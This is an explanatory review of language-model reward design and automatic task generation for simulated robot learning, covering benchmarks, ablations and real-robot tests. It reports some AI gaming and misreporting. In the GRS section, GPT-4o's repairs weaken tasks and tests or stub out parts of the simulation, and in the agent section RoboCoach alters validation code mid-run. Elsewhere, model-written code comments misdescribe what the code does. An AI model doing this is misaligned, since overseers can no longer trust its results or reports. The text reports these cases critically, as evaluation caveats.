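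The new reward uses exactly the same variables as the old one and the same 0.7 threshold. Ma and colleagues suspect that people typically know which quantities matter for a task but are less good at combining them into a reward. That would fit with Booth and colleagues' grid-world experiment.

### Feedback in words

Some goals are hard to write as a fitness function. A humanoid that maximises its speed may move in a way that no person would call running. For such cases, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic reflection with comments from a person who watched the robot, and had GPT-4 write one reward at a time instead of 16.

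The first reward produced something like a forward squat jump. After the first comment, GPT-4 added terms for alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright, and the humanoid did what the person called a "duck walk", with its torso very low. With the next reward, it hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then added a penalty for using the legs unevenly but dropped an earlier penalty for a low torso, which the person had to ask it to restore. By the fifth reward, the humanoid had a more stable gait.

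Twenty students who had no part in the research then watched videos, in random order, of this humanoid and the one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred this humanoid, even though it ran a little slower and so scored lower on the official fitness function, which measures only speed.

The study compared only one pair of policies, so it cannot show how often written feedback would help. Still, producing the preferred policy took five rewards and four short comments, and writing the comments required no knowledge of reinforcement learning.

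### How fair the comparison with experts is

As in the tests of *Text2Reward*, the training settings favoured the human rewards. The benchmarks' designers had tuned settings such as the learning rate to suit their own rewards, and Ma and colleagues left them unchanged. They noticed that learning was less smooth with Eureka's rewards than with the human ones, and suspected that the settings were the cause. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) argues that good settings and a good reward depend on each other, so Eureka's rewards would probably have worked even better with settings tuned for them.

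In other respects, the comparison favoured Eureka. It could try 400 rewards per task and choose among them by F, the measure also used for the final comparison. The human baselines were the designers' published rewards, some of which were weak. An expert with 400 training runs and a readout of every term would probably have found the problem in the kettle reward too. The experiment therefore shows that Eureka's search usually beats a published human reward, but not that GPT-4 designs better rewards than an expert with the same number of attempts. The first batches suggest that, on average, it did not.

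The whole search also relies on F, the fitness function. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) object that Eureka refines rewards but cannot define good performance, so a person has to write that function. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their benchmarks already included F, and they took it as correct.

F was often a rough measure. The kettle task, as described, is for the hands to pour water into the bucket, but F only requires the spout to be within five centimetres of the bucket. A policy could reach the 91% without pouring anything. One of the door tasks is officially described as closing an open door, and Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 that description word for word. But F counts an attempt as a success if the door's handles are far apart, meaning the door is open. GPT-4 could learn which outcome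 counted only from the success rates in the reflection.

Anything F fails to capture is usually missing from the reflection too, since the reflection contains numbers about the reward and nothing about what the robot's behavior looked like. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) re-ran Eureka with GPT-5. A humanoid that should have pushed a package to its target threw it there instead, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

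Finally, Eureka needs a fast simulator that gives the reward function direct access to the state of the world. Training 400 policies for one hour each, which is very little for reinforcement learning, would take a real robot more than two weeks. A reward for the drawer also needs the position of the handle at every step, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to estimate with cameras or other sensors. It is more practical to do the whole search in simulation and transfer only the finished policy. Ma and colleagues report a preliminary experiment in which a real robot learned to hop this way, although a policy trained on a Eureka reward later failed on a physical robot.

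## Making reward search cheaper and more reliable

Eureka uses many of its training runs on rewards that don't contribute to the result. The rewards in a batch come from the same prompt, so they tend to be similar. Good rewards from earlier rounds drop out of the prompt, and every reward that executes gets a full training run, even if its policy isn't improving.

Later systems give the model several different instructions, keep good rewards from every round, or divide training into short slices so that training on weak rewards can stop early. The first two methods aim to find a better reward with the same number of training runs, and only the third reduces the amount of training.

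### Keeping and combining older rewards

*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) adapts its method from evolutionary algorithms. It keeps a database of rewards in 13 groups. To make a new reward, the program picks a group, favouring those with higher average fitness, and then picks parents from that group, favouring the fitter ones. Half the time, GPT-4 receives one parent and changes a single term (mutation). Otherwise it receives two parents and combines their best terms (crossover). The new reward joins the group only if its policy scores at least the group's average. Rewards occasionally move between groups, but the groups mostly evolve separately, which makes it harder for one early success to dominate the search.

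In a simulated driving task, mutation and crossover together did best. Mutation alone, which is closest to Eureka's method, did worst.

REvolve can also use human judgments as its fitness function. In each generation, ten people each compared 20 pairs of short videos, and the Elo system used to rank chess players converted their choices into scores. A new group then rated the best driving policies. REvolve's scored 1575, and Eureka's, developed with the same kind of human feedback, scored 1499. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means people would prefer REvolve's policy to Eureka's about 61% of the time.

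None of this reduced the compute the search needs. One generation of driving policies took about 50 hours on 16 A100 GPUs, so seven generations take about 5,600 GPU-hours. This limited Hazra and colleagues to two random seeds.

RF-Agent, the system of Gao and colleagues, arranges rewards in a tree, with each reward below the one it revises. To choose what to revise next, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs. Starting at the top, the program moves repeatedly to the child with the highest value of

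`Q + λ · ( √(2·log(N_parent + 1) / N_child) + v )`

Q is a normalised score for the reward and its descendants, and N counts visits. The square root is large for rarely visited branches. The last term, v, comes from the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert-level policy. It helps on hard tasks, where early rewards may all score near zero. The weight λ shrinks during the search, so measured scores matter more towards the end.

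RF-Agent uses five types of instruction for revising a reward: change its structure, change its weights, borrow terms from high-scoring rewards elsewhere in the search tree, reason over the revisions that led to it, or write something structurally different. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent needs as many training runs as before.

R2E, from October 2026, has a simpler memory. Chang and colleagues keep a pool of the five best rewards so far, and a new reward enters by beating the worst of them. They use three prompts, which they call roles:

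- The explorer prompt shows the model the best reward and one other from the pool, as examples to depart from.
- The guardian prompt shows only the best reward and asks for cautious changes, such as rescaling a term that dominates.
- The evolver prompt asks the model to combine two rewards from the pool.

The first batch consists of 16 ordinary drafts. In the second batch, the explorer prompt produces 12 rewards, and the guardian and evolver prompts produce two each. The explorer's share then falls steadily, and in the fifth batch the other two prompts produce eight each.

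In one published run, two robot hands had to lift a pot, and the first reward drafts scored zero. An explorer reward added a bonus for upward speed while the pot was well below its target, and another for keeping both hands equally close to their handles. The guardian revision capped the upward speed and flattened the distance terms so that they worked from farther away, and the score rose sharply. Upward speed had misled a policy in one of the pot-lifting rewards that Yang and colleagues examined, so a term's value seems to depend on the rest of the reward.

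The model's comments are unreliable here, as they were in Eureka's runs. The final pot reward includes a term that, according to its comment, discourages unnecessary hand movement. The code instead measures the hands' distance from the handles, so the term is a second reward for grasping.

On a task where a robot hand turns an object, explorer rewards averaged only 4.9, compared with 18.8 for guardian rewards and 17.7 for evolver rewards. But in tests on two other tasks, the final result got worse when Chang and colleagues removed any one of the roles. Keeping a larger pool of past rewards did not always help. On a task where two hands pull the cap off a pen, success was 90% with a pool of five but 56% with a pool of 16, probably because a larger pool includes weaker rewards as parents for new ones.

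### One drawer and the average score

Chang and colleagues compared these systems on six Isaac Gym tasks, giving each the same language model, Qwen3-Max, and 80 rewards per search. The averages are on the normalised scale, where the human reward is 1.

| | Average, six tasks | Drawer success | Drawer, normalised | Average, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 0.38 | 3.1 | 1.13 |
| REvolve | 1.85 | 0.72 | 5.9 | 1.19 |
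| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 0.82 | 6.6 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.00 | 8.1 | 1.36 |

The drawer task, FrankaCabinet, dominates the averages. The human reward succeeds there only 12.3% of the time and F alone practically never, so the formula divides every success rate by 0.123. A perfect policy therefore counts as 8.1. R2E leads Eureka by 1.03 on average, and 0.84 of that comes from the drawer. (REvolve's 1.85 also seems to be a mistake, since its six published task scores average 1.97.)

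The divisor is uncertain because the human reward's success rate has a standard deviation of 0.089 across runs. If that rate had been one standard deviation higher, R2E's perfect result would have scored 4.7, and if it had been one standard deviation lower, about 30. RF-Agent opened the drawer 79% of the time in Gao and colleagues' own experiments with GPT-4o, which gave a score of 10.7, and 82% of the time in this comparison, which gave 6.6. The scores differ this much because the human and sparse baselines were slightly different.

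Normalisation can also make a large improvement look small. On the Anymal task, a four-legged robot has to follow speed commands, and F is the negative of its tracking error. The error is 1.96 after training on F alone and 0.023 with the human reward. R2E reduced it to 0.0135, 42% below the human result, but its normalised score is only 1.005, compared with 1 for the human reward.

The drawer result, a rise from 38% to 100%, is still a large practical improvement. R2E also came first on all six tasks, although its developers ran the comparison. If each task's score were capped at 3, the limit Ma and colleagues set for Eureka, the four averages would be 1.44, 1.49, 1.55 and 1.64. The order would stay the same, but the differences would be modest.

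Gao and colleagues' earlier results suggest that search structure matters more when the language model is weaker. Without the drawer, RF-Agent scored 1.34 against Eureka's 1.19 with GPT-4o, and 1.25 against 0.83 with the smaller GPT-4o mini.

### Stopping weak rewards early

*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reward as a bandit problem, named after the gambler's problem of finding the best of several slot machines without losing much on the rest. ORSO starts a separate policy for each reward and divides training into slices, each a hundredth of a full run. After every slice, F scores the policy that has just trained, and a selection rule picks the next one to train.

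The rule that worked best on average adds up how far each policy's results have fallen short over its slices of training, and is meant to keep these totals about equal. With a poor reward, the total grows quickly and training pauses, while training with a good reward continues. Ten slices for each of eight rewards take less training than one full run, so a brief trial of every reward leaves most of the training budget for the promising ones.

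With a budget of 15 full runs, ORSO scored 56% higher than the usual method of training every reward to the end. On a single GPU, it reached human level about as fast as the usual method did on up to eight GPUs. Sets of eight rewards worked best. These budgets are small compared with Eureka's 80 runs, and ORSO's advantage could be smaller when there is enough compute to train every reward fully.

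Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much training ORSO wastes, but the proof assumes that the best reward is never behind the others. They warn that early performance can be misleading. A reward that starts slowly and later overtakes the rest would break this assumption, and a greedy selection rule might abandon that reward.

### Comparing rewards on a half-trained policy

*RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies when a comparison between rewards becomes reliable. The method copies a half-trained policy and its training state once for each reward, trains each copy briefly on its own reward, and scores all the copies with the same measure of success. Because the copies start from the same point, differences in earlier training cannot favour one reward.

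They tried this on the drawer task with three hand-written rewards, at four points in training and with trials of four lengths. A comparison counted as reliable if the same reward won at least three quarters of the repeats by a clear margin:

- After 500 training iterations, no comparison was reliable. A weak policy rarely reaches the situations in which the rewards differ.
- After 1,000, only the trials of 200 and 400 iterations were reliable.
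- After 1,500, trials of 50 and 100 iterations reliably favoured one reward, while trials of 400 reliably favoured another.
- After 2,000, again no comparison was reliable.

Rankings from a weak policy are unreliable, but further training did not steadily improve them. A candidate that consistently wins in a short trial can also be the wrong choice for a longer one.

The most useful reward may change during training too. Wu and colleagues tried training on a dense warm-up reward first and then switching to one closer to the task. Each row below averages eight seeds:

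| Training on the drawer task | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward from the start | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Task reward from the start, with extra training to match the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Warm-up for 50 iterations, then task reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Warm-up for 100 iterations, then task reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The difference between peaks of 0.215 and 0.389 could easily be chance (p = 0.305), because peaks without a warm-up ranged from 0 to 0.69 across seeds. Extra training alone produced most of the difference. In a separate eight-seed experiment on ways of switching rewards, an abrupt switch at iteration 50 peaked at only 0.185. The improvement in final success is more interesting because extra training did not produce it.

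These results support using a short warm-up more than using brief trials to decide when to switch rewards. The switch at iteration 50 came long before the rewards could be compared reliably. Three automatic rules that switched rewards based on results during training peaked at 0.051 to 0.113, worse than training with no warm-up.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with two sets of rewards written by a language model. In a lightly curated set, the warm-up raised average peak success from 0.145 to 0.207, but training directly did better on the three seeds they used to choose a schedule. In a set with minimal filtering, the warm-up raised average peak success from 0.211 to 0.639 and also did better on those three seeds. No schedule was best for every set. On a simpler ball-balancing task, every method reached the maximum score, so a warm-up was unnecessary.

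Gao and colleagues score a policy by its best checkpoint rather than its final one, so a policy could score high on the drawer task even if it stopped opening the drawer later in training.

### Reading the logs and watching the robot

Eureka's reflection is a fixed list of numbers. Several systems from 2026 instead use coding agents, which are language models that can open files, run programs and act on the output. These agents can read the full training logs and, in some systems, watch videos of the robot before editing anything. One agent described in the survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) splits the instruction into subtasks and checks videos alongside a reward log for each.

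*HARBOR* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) runs several agents in parallel. Each trains with its own version of the reward and returns a short summary, which a main agent uses to decide what to change next. HARBOR, Eureka and REvolve were compared on four tasks, with the same Opus model and the same amount of time. On two of the tasks, every system succeeded at least 93% of the time. On a third, putting an object into a drawer, HARBOR succeeded 94% of the time, REvolve 36% and Eureka 0%. Only HARBOR and REvolve identified that the robot was not lifting the object high enough and was hitting the drawer.

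HARBOR also stacked three cubes in 89% of attempts, while the other systems never did. However, HARBOR used human-written advice to build a reward in stages, which Eureka and REvolve had to work out from scratch. In a separate test on pushing a cube, HARBOR completed the reward stage in nine of ten attempts with its templates, reference material and advice, and in two of ten without them. Much of its advantage may therefore come from prepared knowledge.

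The agents also record what they learn. With notes from an earlier run, HARBOR redesigned the stacking reward in 30 minutes instead of four hours. The earlier run was on the same task, though, so the speedup may not carry over to new tasks.

In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), an agent ran more than 70 experiments on a simulated four-legged robot. The agent diagnosed failures, edited rewards and terrain settings, launched jobs and proposed what to try next, while a person set the overall direction. In the best run, the robot lasted until the time limit in 97% of attempts, and five repeats on different GPUs reproduced the result.

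An agent that can edit the whole training setup may also change the code that measures success. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of such agents, describes one called RoboCoach that enlarged the model, changed the learning rate and corrected the validation code in a single run. Such a correction may be justified, but scores from before and after it can't be compared. Another system in the review avoids this problem by keeping the objective and the evaluation command fixed, and by not letting the agents that edit code measure the results.

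### Spending a fixed number of training runs

Model calls usually cost less than training in a reward search. R2E's 80 rewards cost less than one yuan per task in model fees, while training took 46 minutes to 12 hours on four RTX 4090 GPUs. Agents that read logs and watch videos cost more. Li and colleagues estimate $31 for the reward stage of the cube-pushing task. It often makes sense to generate extra reward drafts and train policies on only a selection of them.

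Chang and colleagues also varied the number of rounds and the size of each batch. On the pen task, the results were:

| Rounds × rewards per round | Total rewards | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 0.39 |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 0.65 |
| 5 × 16 | 80 | 0.90 |
| 7 × 16 | 112 | 0.92 |
| 5 × 24 | 120 | 0.95 |

With small budgets, more rounds helped more than larger batches. A search with 40 rewards over five rounds did better than one with 48 over three, and the same was true on the other two tasks tested. Beyond 80 rewards, the improvements were smaller.

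Nobody has tested the following plan as a whole, but it is a reasonable way to spend the equivalent of 40 full training runs:

1. Fix F and the evaluation code. Then train the existing reward, or F alone if there is none, on five seeds. This takes 5 runs and shows how much results vary by chance.
2. Do five rounds of eight rewards, varying the instructions and keeping the best few rewards from all rounds. Train all eight for a quarter of a run, and continue only the best two to the end. This takes 3.5 runs per round, or 17.5 in total.
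3. If every reward in a round still scores near zero after a quarter of a run, do not rank them yet. Train a few for longer, or try a short warm-up on an easier reward. This leaves 2.5 runs for such cases.
4. Train the best three rewards on five new seeds each, which takes the remaining 15 runs. Choose between them by final success as well as peak success, and look at each task's raw score before averaging.

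## Generating task code for a tabletop manipulation library

A reward search improves how a policy learns one task, but someone still has to write that task. Hand-written benchmarks for robot manipulation usually contain tens to hundreds of tasks, and each new one needs a scene, a goal and some evidence that a robot can do it. *GenSim* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to expand a library of ten tasks to more than 100, then trained policies on it.

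### The tasks GenSim started from

The library builds on Ravens, a benchmark that Zeng, Florence and colleagues introduced in *Transporter Networks* (2020). In Ravens, a simulated robot arm works on a tabletop of half a metre by one metre. Depending on the task, it fits blocks into holes, stacks them into a pyramid, arranges a rope or pushes piles of small objects into a target area. CLIPort, a later system by Shridhar, Manuelli and Fox, added English instructions to such tasks, so one policy can learn many tasks and use the instruction to choose between them. GenSim starts from ten CLIPort tasks.

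An action in Ravens consists of two gripper poses, one for picking an object up and one for putting it down. A push also uses two poses, one for its start and one for its end. The policy chooses the poses from a top-down view of the table, and ready-made code moves the arm.

Ravens also has a scripted demonstrator, called an oracle, that can read the true pose of every object, while the policy has to work out poses from the image (*Equivariant Transporter Network*, 2022). Policies learn by imitating the oracle's recorded attempts. With 100 recordings, Zeng and colleagues' policy succeeded more than 90% of the time on most of the ten tasks.

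In this setup, a language model only has to list the objects, say where each should end up and write an instruction. An existing scripted oracle can use the list of targets to produce the demonstration, and existing code can use it to score the result, so the model doesn't have to write a controller or a dense reward. If the oracle cannot finish a task, the task is probably flawed, and this can be discovered without training a policy. The drawback is that every task must be solvable by picking, placing and pushing.

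### How GenSim adds a task

GenSim goes through six steps for each new task:

1. **Propose a task.** The prompt lists the available 3D objects, some good tasks from the library, the names of past tasks, and some bad tasks with reasons. GPT-4 returns a name, a one-sentence description and the objects it needs.
2. **Retrieve similar code.** GPT-4 chooses existing tasks to use as references. For a coloured arch, it chose four programs, including one for an arch and one for a block tower.
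3. **Write the code.** GPT-4 writes the new task as a Python class in the same format.
4. **Run it.** The program checks the syntax, builds the scene and has the oracle attempt the task.
5. **Judge it.** GPT-4 answers three times, independently, whether the task is new enough and whether the code matches the description. The task is accepted only if the answers agree.
6. **Store it.** The new task can now serve as a reference for later ones.

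Wang and colleagues made GPT-4's sampling more random in the first step than in the coding step, to increase variety. They also collected the model's common mistakes in an "error book" and used them in prompts. Code for difficult tasks was more stable when the model reviewed these mistakes and the simulator's functions before coding, but this cost more.

The judging step can catch errors that running the code does not. GPT-4 once proposed a task of moving L-shaped blocks into new holes in a set colour order from left to right. In one review, it rejected the task as too similar to an existing one. In another, it pointed out that the code placed the holes at random, so filling them in colour order would not fill them from left to right.

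In exploratory mode, GPT-4 is prompted to write a task that differs from those in the library. This mode produced 120 tasks. In goal-directed mode, the user names a target task, such as building a car from blocks. GPT-4 can write that task directly or propose simpler tasks that should help a policy learn it. These simpler tasks form a curriculum of sorts, but the prompt doesn't include any information about what the policy can already do.

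### A generated task

One of GPT-4's tasks is colour-ordered insertion, which combines two of the original tasks: inserting a block into a hole and matching blocks to coloured bowls. In simplified form, the code looks like this:

```
class ColorOrderedInsertion(Task):
    max_steps = 20
    instruction = "put the {color} L shape block in the L shape hole"

    def reset(env):
        for color in [red, blue, green, yellow]:
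            hole[color] = add(L_HOLE, random_pose(), color, fixed=True)
        for color in [red, blue, green, yellow]:
            block[color] = add(L_BLOCK, random_pose(), color)
        for color in [red, blue, green, yellow]:
            add_goal(object=block[color], target=pose(hole[color]),
                     check_rotation=True, credit=1/4,
                     text=instruction.format(color))
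```

Each reset puts the blocks and holes in new places, so one short program can generate as many different scenes as training needs. Each of the four goals is worth a quarter of the credit, and a block has to match its hole in both position and rotation.

The full program also builds a table of the colours and their order but never uses it. The order comes only from the loop that adds the goals. The instruction specifies the colour of the block but not of the hole, although there are four holes, so a policy has to learn from the demonstrations that the colours should match. A policy trained on this task alone still scored 93 out of 100.

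### From valid syntax to a finished demonstration

Wang and colleagues measure the quality of generated code with three checks. A task that fails one check also fails those after it.

| Check | What it requires | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax correct | Valid Python in the requested format | The answer is badly formatted |
| Runtime verified | The scene loads and the code runs | The code asks for an object file that does not exist |
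| Task completed | The oracle reaches every goal | A block is too large to stack |

The results depended heavily on the model and the prompt. The conference slides for *GenSim* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2024) show seven pass rates for the second check, from 33% to 90%. GPT-4 did better with separate prompts for the description and the code than with one prompt for both, and better with plenty of reference code than with little.

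To compare models, Wang and colleagues held back ten tasks and had each model write every task three times. GPT-4 did best. Code Llama, an open-weight model, initially either copied the example in its prompt or gave random answers. Fine-tuning on GPT-4's tasks brought it to about the level of GPT-3.5, although its code sometimes didn't match the task's goal. When the task was to put a cylinder on a pallet and then a block on top, the fine-tuned Code Llama left out the pallet, and GPT-4 got the order wrong.

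### Instructions that do not match the task

A task can pass all three checks even if its instruction doesn't match its code. In one of GPT-4's tasks, the instruction is to put each cylinder on the stand of its own colour, but the code has the robot stack as many cylinders as possible on the same block.

A pyramid task that Wang and colleagues publish as an example has a similar problem. The instruction is to build a pyramid in each of four zones, with red, blue, green and yellow blocks "from bottom to top". The code defines six positions per pyramid but uses only the first four. In each zone, the red, blue and green blocks go side by side on the table, and the yellow one goes on top of the red and blue. The oracle can still get full credit, because the score depends only on the targets in the code.

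Weaker models made this kind of mistake in simpler tasks. GPT-3.5 wrote a task in which each cylinder should go into the container of the same colour. Its code shuffles the cylinders' colours and the containers' colours separately, then pairs them by their place in the list. As a result, a cylinder's target is a container meant for a different colour three times out of four.

A wrong instruction could do more damage when a policy trains on many tasks, because the policy relies on the instruction to select the task. A policy that trains on a single task can ignore the instruction and copy the demonstrations.

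Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that a person watch a video of each demonstration. Three people with different amounts of simulation experience did this for 30 generated tasks, averaging about 12 seconds each. At that speed, one person could check all 120 tasks in under half an hour. But the reviewers approved 80%, 63% and 41% of the tasks, so they evidently had very different standards.

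The library also contains repeats, so it has fewer distinct tasks than task names. Wang and colleagues list six names that amount to two tasks, such as putting coloured blocks or balls into coloured bowls. Outside researchers have since measured how varied the generated tasks are.

### What policies learned from the tasks

The generated tasks were about as easy to learn as the originals. With 200 demonstrations each, policies trained on one task at a time averaged 75.8% on a sample of GPT-4's tasks and 76.6% on CLIPort's. Tasks with ropes or piles were much harder. Policies scored 31% on a task with two ropes and 28% on moving piles along a line.

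Training on generated tasks alongside the original ones also helped policies learn the originals. With as few as five demonstrations of a CLIPort task, joint training improved performance by more than 50%. Wang and colleagues chose the added tasks by comparing embeddings of the task code, which are numerical summaries that group similar programs together. Pretraining on tasks from other sources, including people and a fine-tuned open-weight model, brought similar improvements. This suggests that having more related tasks mattered more than their source.

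A policy trained only on generated tasks scored about 40% on tasks it had never seen. The score includes partial credit, so it is not the share of tasks completed. Wang and colleagues also used the embeddings to choose the test tasks, and left out some that were very different, such as the Tower of Hanoi. The result therefore shows transfer to related tasks within the same simulator. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, with policies trained on all ten original CLIPort tasks succeeding less than 5% of the time on GPT-4's tasks.

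For the real-robot test, Wang and colleagues pretrained policies in simulation and then fine-tuned them on a small amount of real data, between 10 and 25 examples per task in the nine tasks with published details. The robot was an XArm-7 with a suction gripper, a different arm from the simulated one. It made ten attempts at each of 12 tasks, many of which needed several steps.

The robot succeeded in 62.5% of attempts after pretraining on 70 generated tasks. Its success rate was about 15 percentage points lower after pretraining on 50 tasks, and more than 20 points lower after pretraining on CLIPort's tasks alone. The 25% improvement over baselines in the paper's abstract matches the results on the nine published tasks, where success rose from 43.3% with CLIPort's tasks to 68.8% with 70 generated ones. On the hardest of the nine, building a wheel out of blocks, the robot succeeded in 30%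 of attempts after pretraining on 70 tasks and never after pretraining on the other sets of tasks.

With 120 attempts per policy, a difference of 15 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is less clear. A policy that trains on more tasks may also see more demonstrations in total, and the experiment did not include a comparison with 70 tasks written by people. The results support adding tasks to a small library, but do not show whether the gains continue much beyond 70 tasks.

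### Objects with joints: GenSim2

Opening a drawer takes more than picking and placing objects from above. *GenSim2* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to articulated objects (those with moving parts), such as laptops, safes and boxes with lids. Half of its 100 generated tasks consist of a single motion, such as opening a box, and half are sequences, such as opening a box, putting a ball inside and closing the box.

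For these tasks, it is not enough to tell an oracle where each object should end up. The gripper has to approach a lid from the right side, make contact and follow the lid as it turns. GenSim2 therefore has a language model write instructions for a motion planner as well as the task code:

1. The model writes the task, and the simulator renders a picture of the scene.
2. GPT-4V, a model that accepts images, receives the picture and a set of labelled points on the object. It writes constraints on where the gripper should be relative to those points.
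3. An optimiser finds a gripper pose that satisfies the constraints.
4. GPT-4V writes the movements before and after that pose, such as an approach followed by a push or a turn.
5. Optionally, the model reviews the result and tries again.

Because the constraints refer to points on the object, the same plan can work on a different laptop or safe. To make planning easier, Hua and colleagues left only one joint movable on each object. A language model can also write a reward function, which PPO can use to train a policy as an alternative to the planner.

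Hua and colleagues measured how often the whole pipeline ran without an error (execution) and how often it then solved the task (solution). They compared GenSim2 with RoboGen, another open-source task generator, which relies on generated rewards and reinforcement learning for such tasks:

| | Execution | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Single motion, GenSim2 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Single motion, RoboGen | 0.94 | 0.58 |
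| Sequence built from existing tasks, GenSim2 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Sequence planned from scratch, GenSim2 with GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Sequence planned from scratch, GenSim2 with o1 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Sequence, RoboGen | 0.76 | 0.43 |

By this stage, crashing code was no longer the main problem. On single motions, code from both systems ran equally often, and GenSim2 did better only because it solved more of the tasks. Building a sequence from tasks that already worked was also more reliable than planning one from scratch, even with o1, an early reasoning model.

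Without images, the language model often got the constraints wrong because it lacked details of the object's shape. Asking for the constraints first and then the movements worked better than asking for the whole plan at once. GPT-4V was less dependable at judging plans shown as images and sometimes gave irrelevant answers. The pipeline still needed some human help.

Hua and colleagues then trained a policy on demonstrations from the planner. The policy takes as input a point cloud without colour, which is a set of 3D points measured by depth cameras. One such policy learned 24 tasks, and its success rate fell by less than three percentage points on objects it had not seen in training.

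They also tested eight tasks on a real arm, with ten attempts at each. A policy trained on ten real demonstrations per task succeeded 36% of the time. One trained only on simulated demonstrations, 100 per task, succeeded 43% of the time, and one trained on both succeeded 58% of the time. With 80 attempts per policy, the difference between the first two is too small to be conclusive, but the improvement from combining the data is more convincing. Combining the data didn't help on every task, though. The combined policy never opened the box, while the simulation-only policy opened it in half its attempts. Unlike the first GenSim experiment, this one tested the robot on tasks it had practised in simulation, so it measures the value of the generated demonstrations more than the value of a varied library.

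### What newer models have changed

A better model alone did not make GenSim's original method reliable. *GRS* (Zook, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o with slightly modified GenSim prompts to write tasks for ten real tabletop scenes. When the model wrote each task once, from text alone, the oracle earned an average of 0.47, where 1 means it reached every goal. This average excludes programs that crashed.

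Zook and colleagues then had GPT-4o write tests for each task and make up to ten repairs. This raised the average to 0.65, or 0.71 if the model could also repair the tests. However, some of these repairs made the task easier by removing objects, enlarging the target areas or allowing more steps. Sometimes the model replaced parts of the simulation with a stand-in, which bypassed the behaviour the test was meant to check. One of the published tests is also very weak because it passes as soon as the oracle attempts a single pick-and-place, even if that achieves nothing.

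Using error messages to repair generated tasks has since become common. According to the survey *Towards Agentic Robots*, RoboLab sends syntax errors and problems with 3D objects back to the model that wrote the task. HARBOR, the multi-agent system that also writes rewards, checks a new task's scene, starting state, ending conditions, actions and observations separately. PARTNR generates success checks that include the order in which things must happen. *Towards Agentic Robots* warns that a repair can change a task's meaning or difficulty, so it is necessary to check the repaired task's goal as well as test whether a robot can do it.

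*GenDexHand* (2025) extends task generation from simple grippers to robot hands with fingers, which Wang and colleagues had left for future work. To make these tasks learnable, it restricts some of the hand's joints, uses motion planning and splits tasks into parts. Together these measures improved success by an average of 53.4% over existing methods.

The newest coding agents may remove the need for a ready-made oracle. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (2026), agents wrote programs to solve 28 existing simulated environments without the hand-designed skills that conventional planners use. With GPT-6 Astra, the programs succeeded 99% of the time in two-dimensional environments without dynamics and 93% of the time in three-dimensional ones. With dynamics, they succeeded 97% of the time in two dimensions and 65% in a harder three-dimensional group. A task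 generator with such an agent could propose tasks that no existing script can demonstrate, although the agent would still often fail on contact-rich 3D tasks.

People still check some of this work. For *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), coding agents furnished a simulated one-bedroom apartment with working appliances, liquids and cloth, and a person reviewed the result.

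## Generating the task, the scene and the training method together

GenSim started with a table, a stock of objects and a scripted oracle that could solve any task made up of picks, places and pushes. In *RoboGen*, Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 little more than a robot and an object, and had it come up with the task, the other objects, their layout, the steps, a way to learn each step and the rewards. They call this approach generative simulation.

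The main attraction of generating all three together is that it saves engineers work. The RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory in Boston, points out that producing more data for one simulated task takes little extra effort, because the same engineering work serves many attempts. Each new task needs that work again, which limits how varied the data can be.

### A microwave and a bowl of soup

RoboGen illustrates several of its stages with a microwave. Each stage takes the previous one's output as given, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it:

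1. Propose a task. GPT-4 receives a list of the microwave's joints and labelled parts, and proposes heating a bowl of soup. It also names the extra objects the task needs. If the label on the timer knob is wrong, every later stage will refer to the wrong part.
2. Find the objects. The program searches for a bowl in Objaverse, a public collection of more than 800,000 3D models. The text labels there are unreliable, so a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, checks what each candidate looks like. If the wrong object gets through, training still runs, but on a different task.
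3. Set sizes and joint angles. The downloaded models have no dependable scale, so GPT-4 supplies one. A bowl wider than the microwave makes the task impossible. If the door starts open, a step that consists of opening it is finished before the robot moves.
4. Place everything. A bowl that starts inside the microwave leaves little to do, and a bowl behind it may be out of reach.
5. Split the task into sub-tasks. If GPT-4 forgets to open the door, no reward for moving the bowl can make up for it.
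6. Choose a learning method for each sub-task, and write a reward where the method needs one.
7. Learn the sub-tasks in order.

For the soup, a workable split would be:

| Sub-task | Method | What the next sub-task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Grip the door | Motion planning | The gripper is on the door, not the frame |
| Open the door | Reinforcement learning | The gap is wide enough for the bowl |
| Grip the bowl | Motion planning | The bowl is still upright |
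| Move the bowl inside | Reinforcement learning | The bowl is clear of the door |
| Grip and close the door | Planning, then learning | The door is shut |
| Grip and turn the timer | Planning, then learning | (none) |

A motion planner computes a collision-free path to a chosen point, which suits reaching for things. Reinforcement learning suits steps in which the robot has to keep pushing or pulling on something. Trajectory optimisation adjusts a whole sequence of actions at once, using a simulator that can calculate how a small change in each action would affect the result. RoboGen uses trajectory optimisation for soft materials such as dough.

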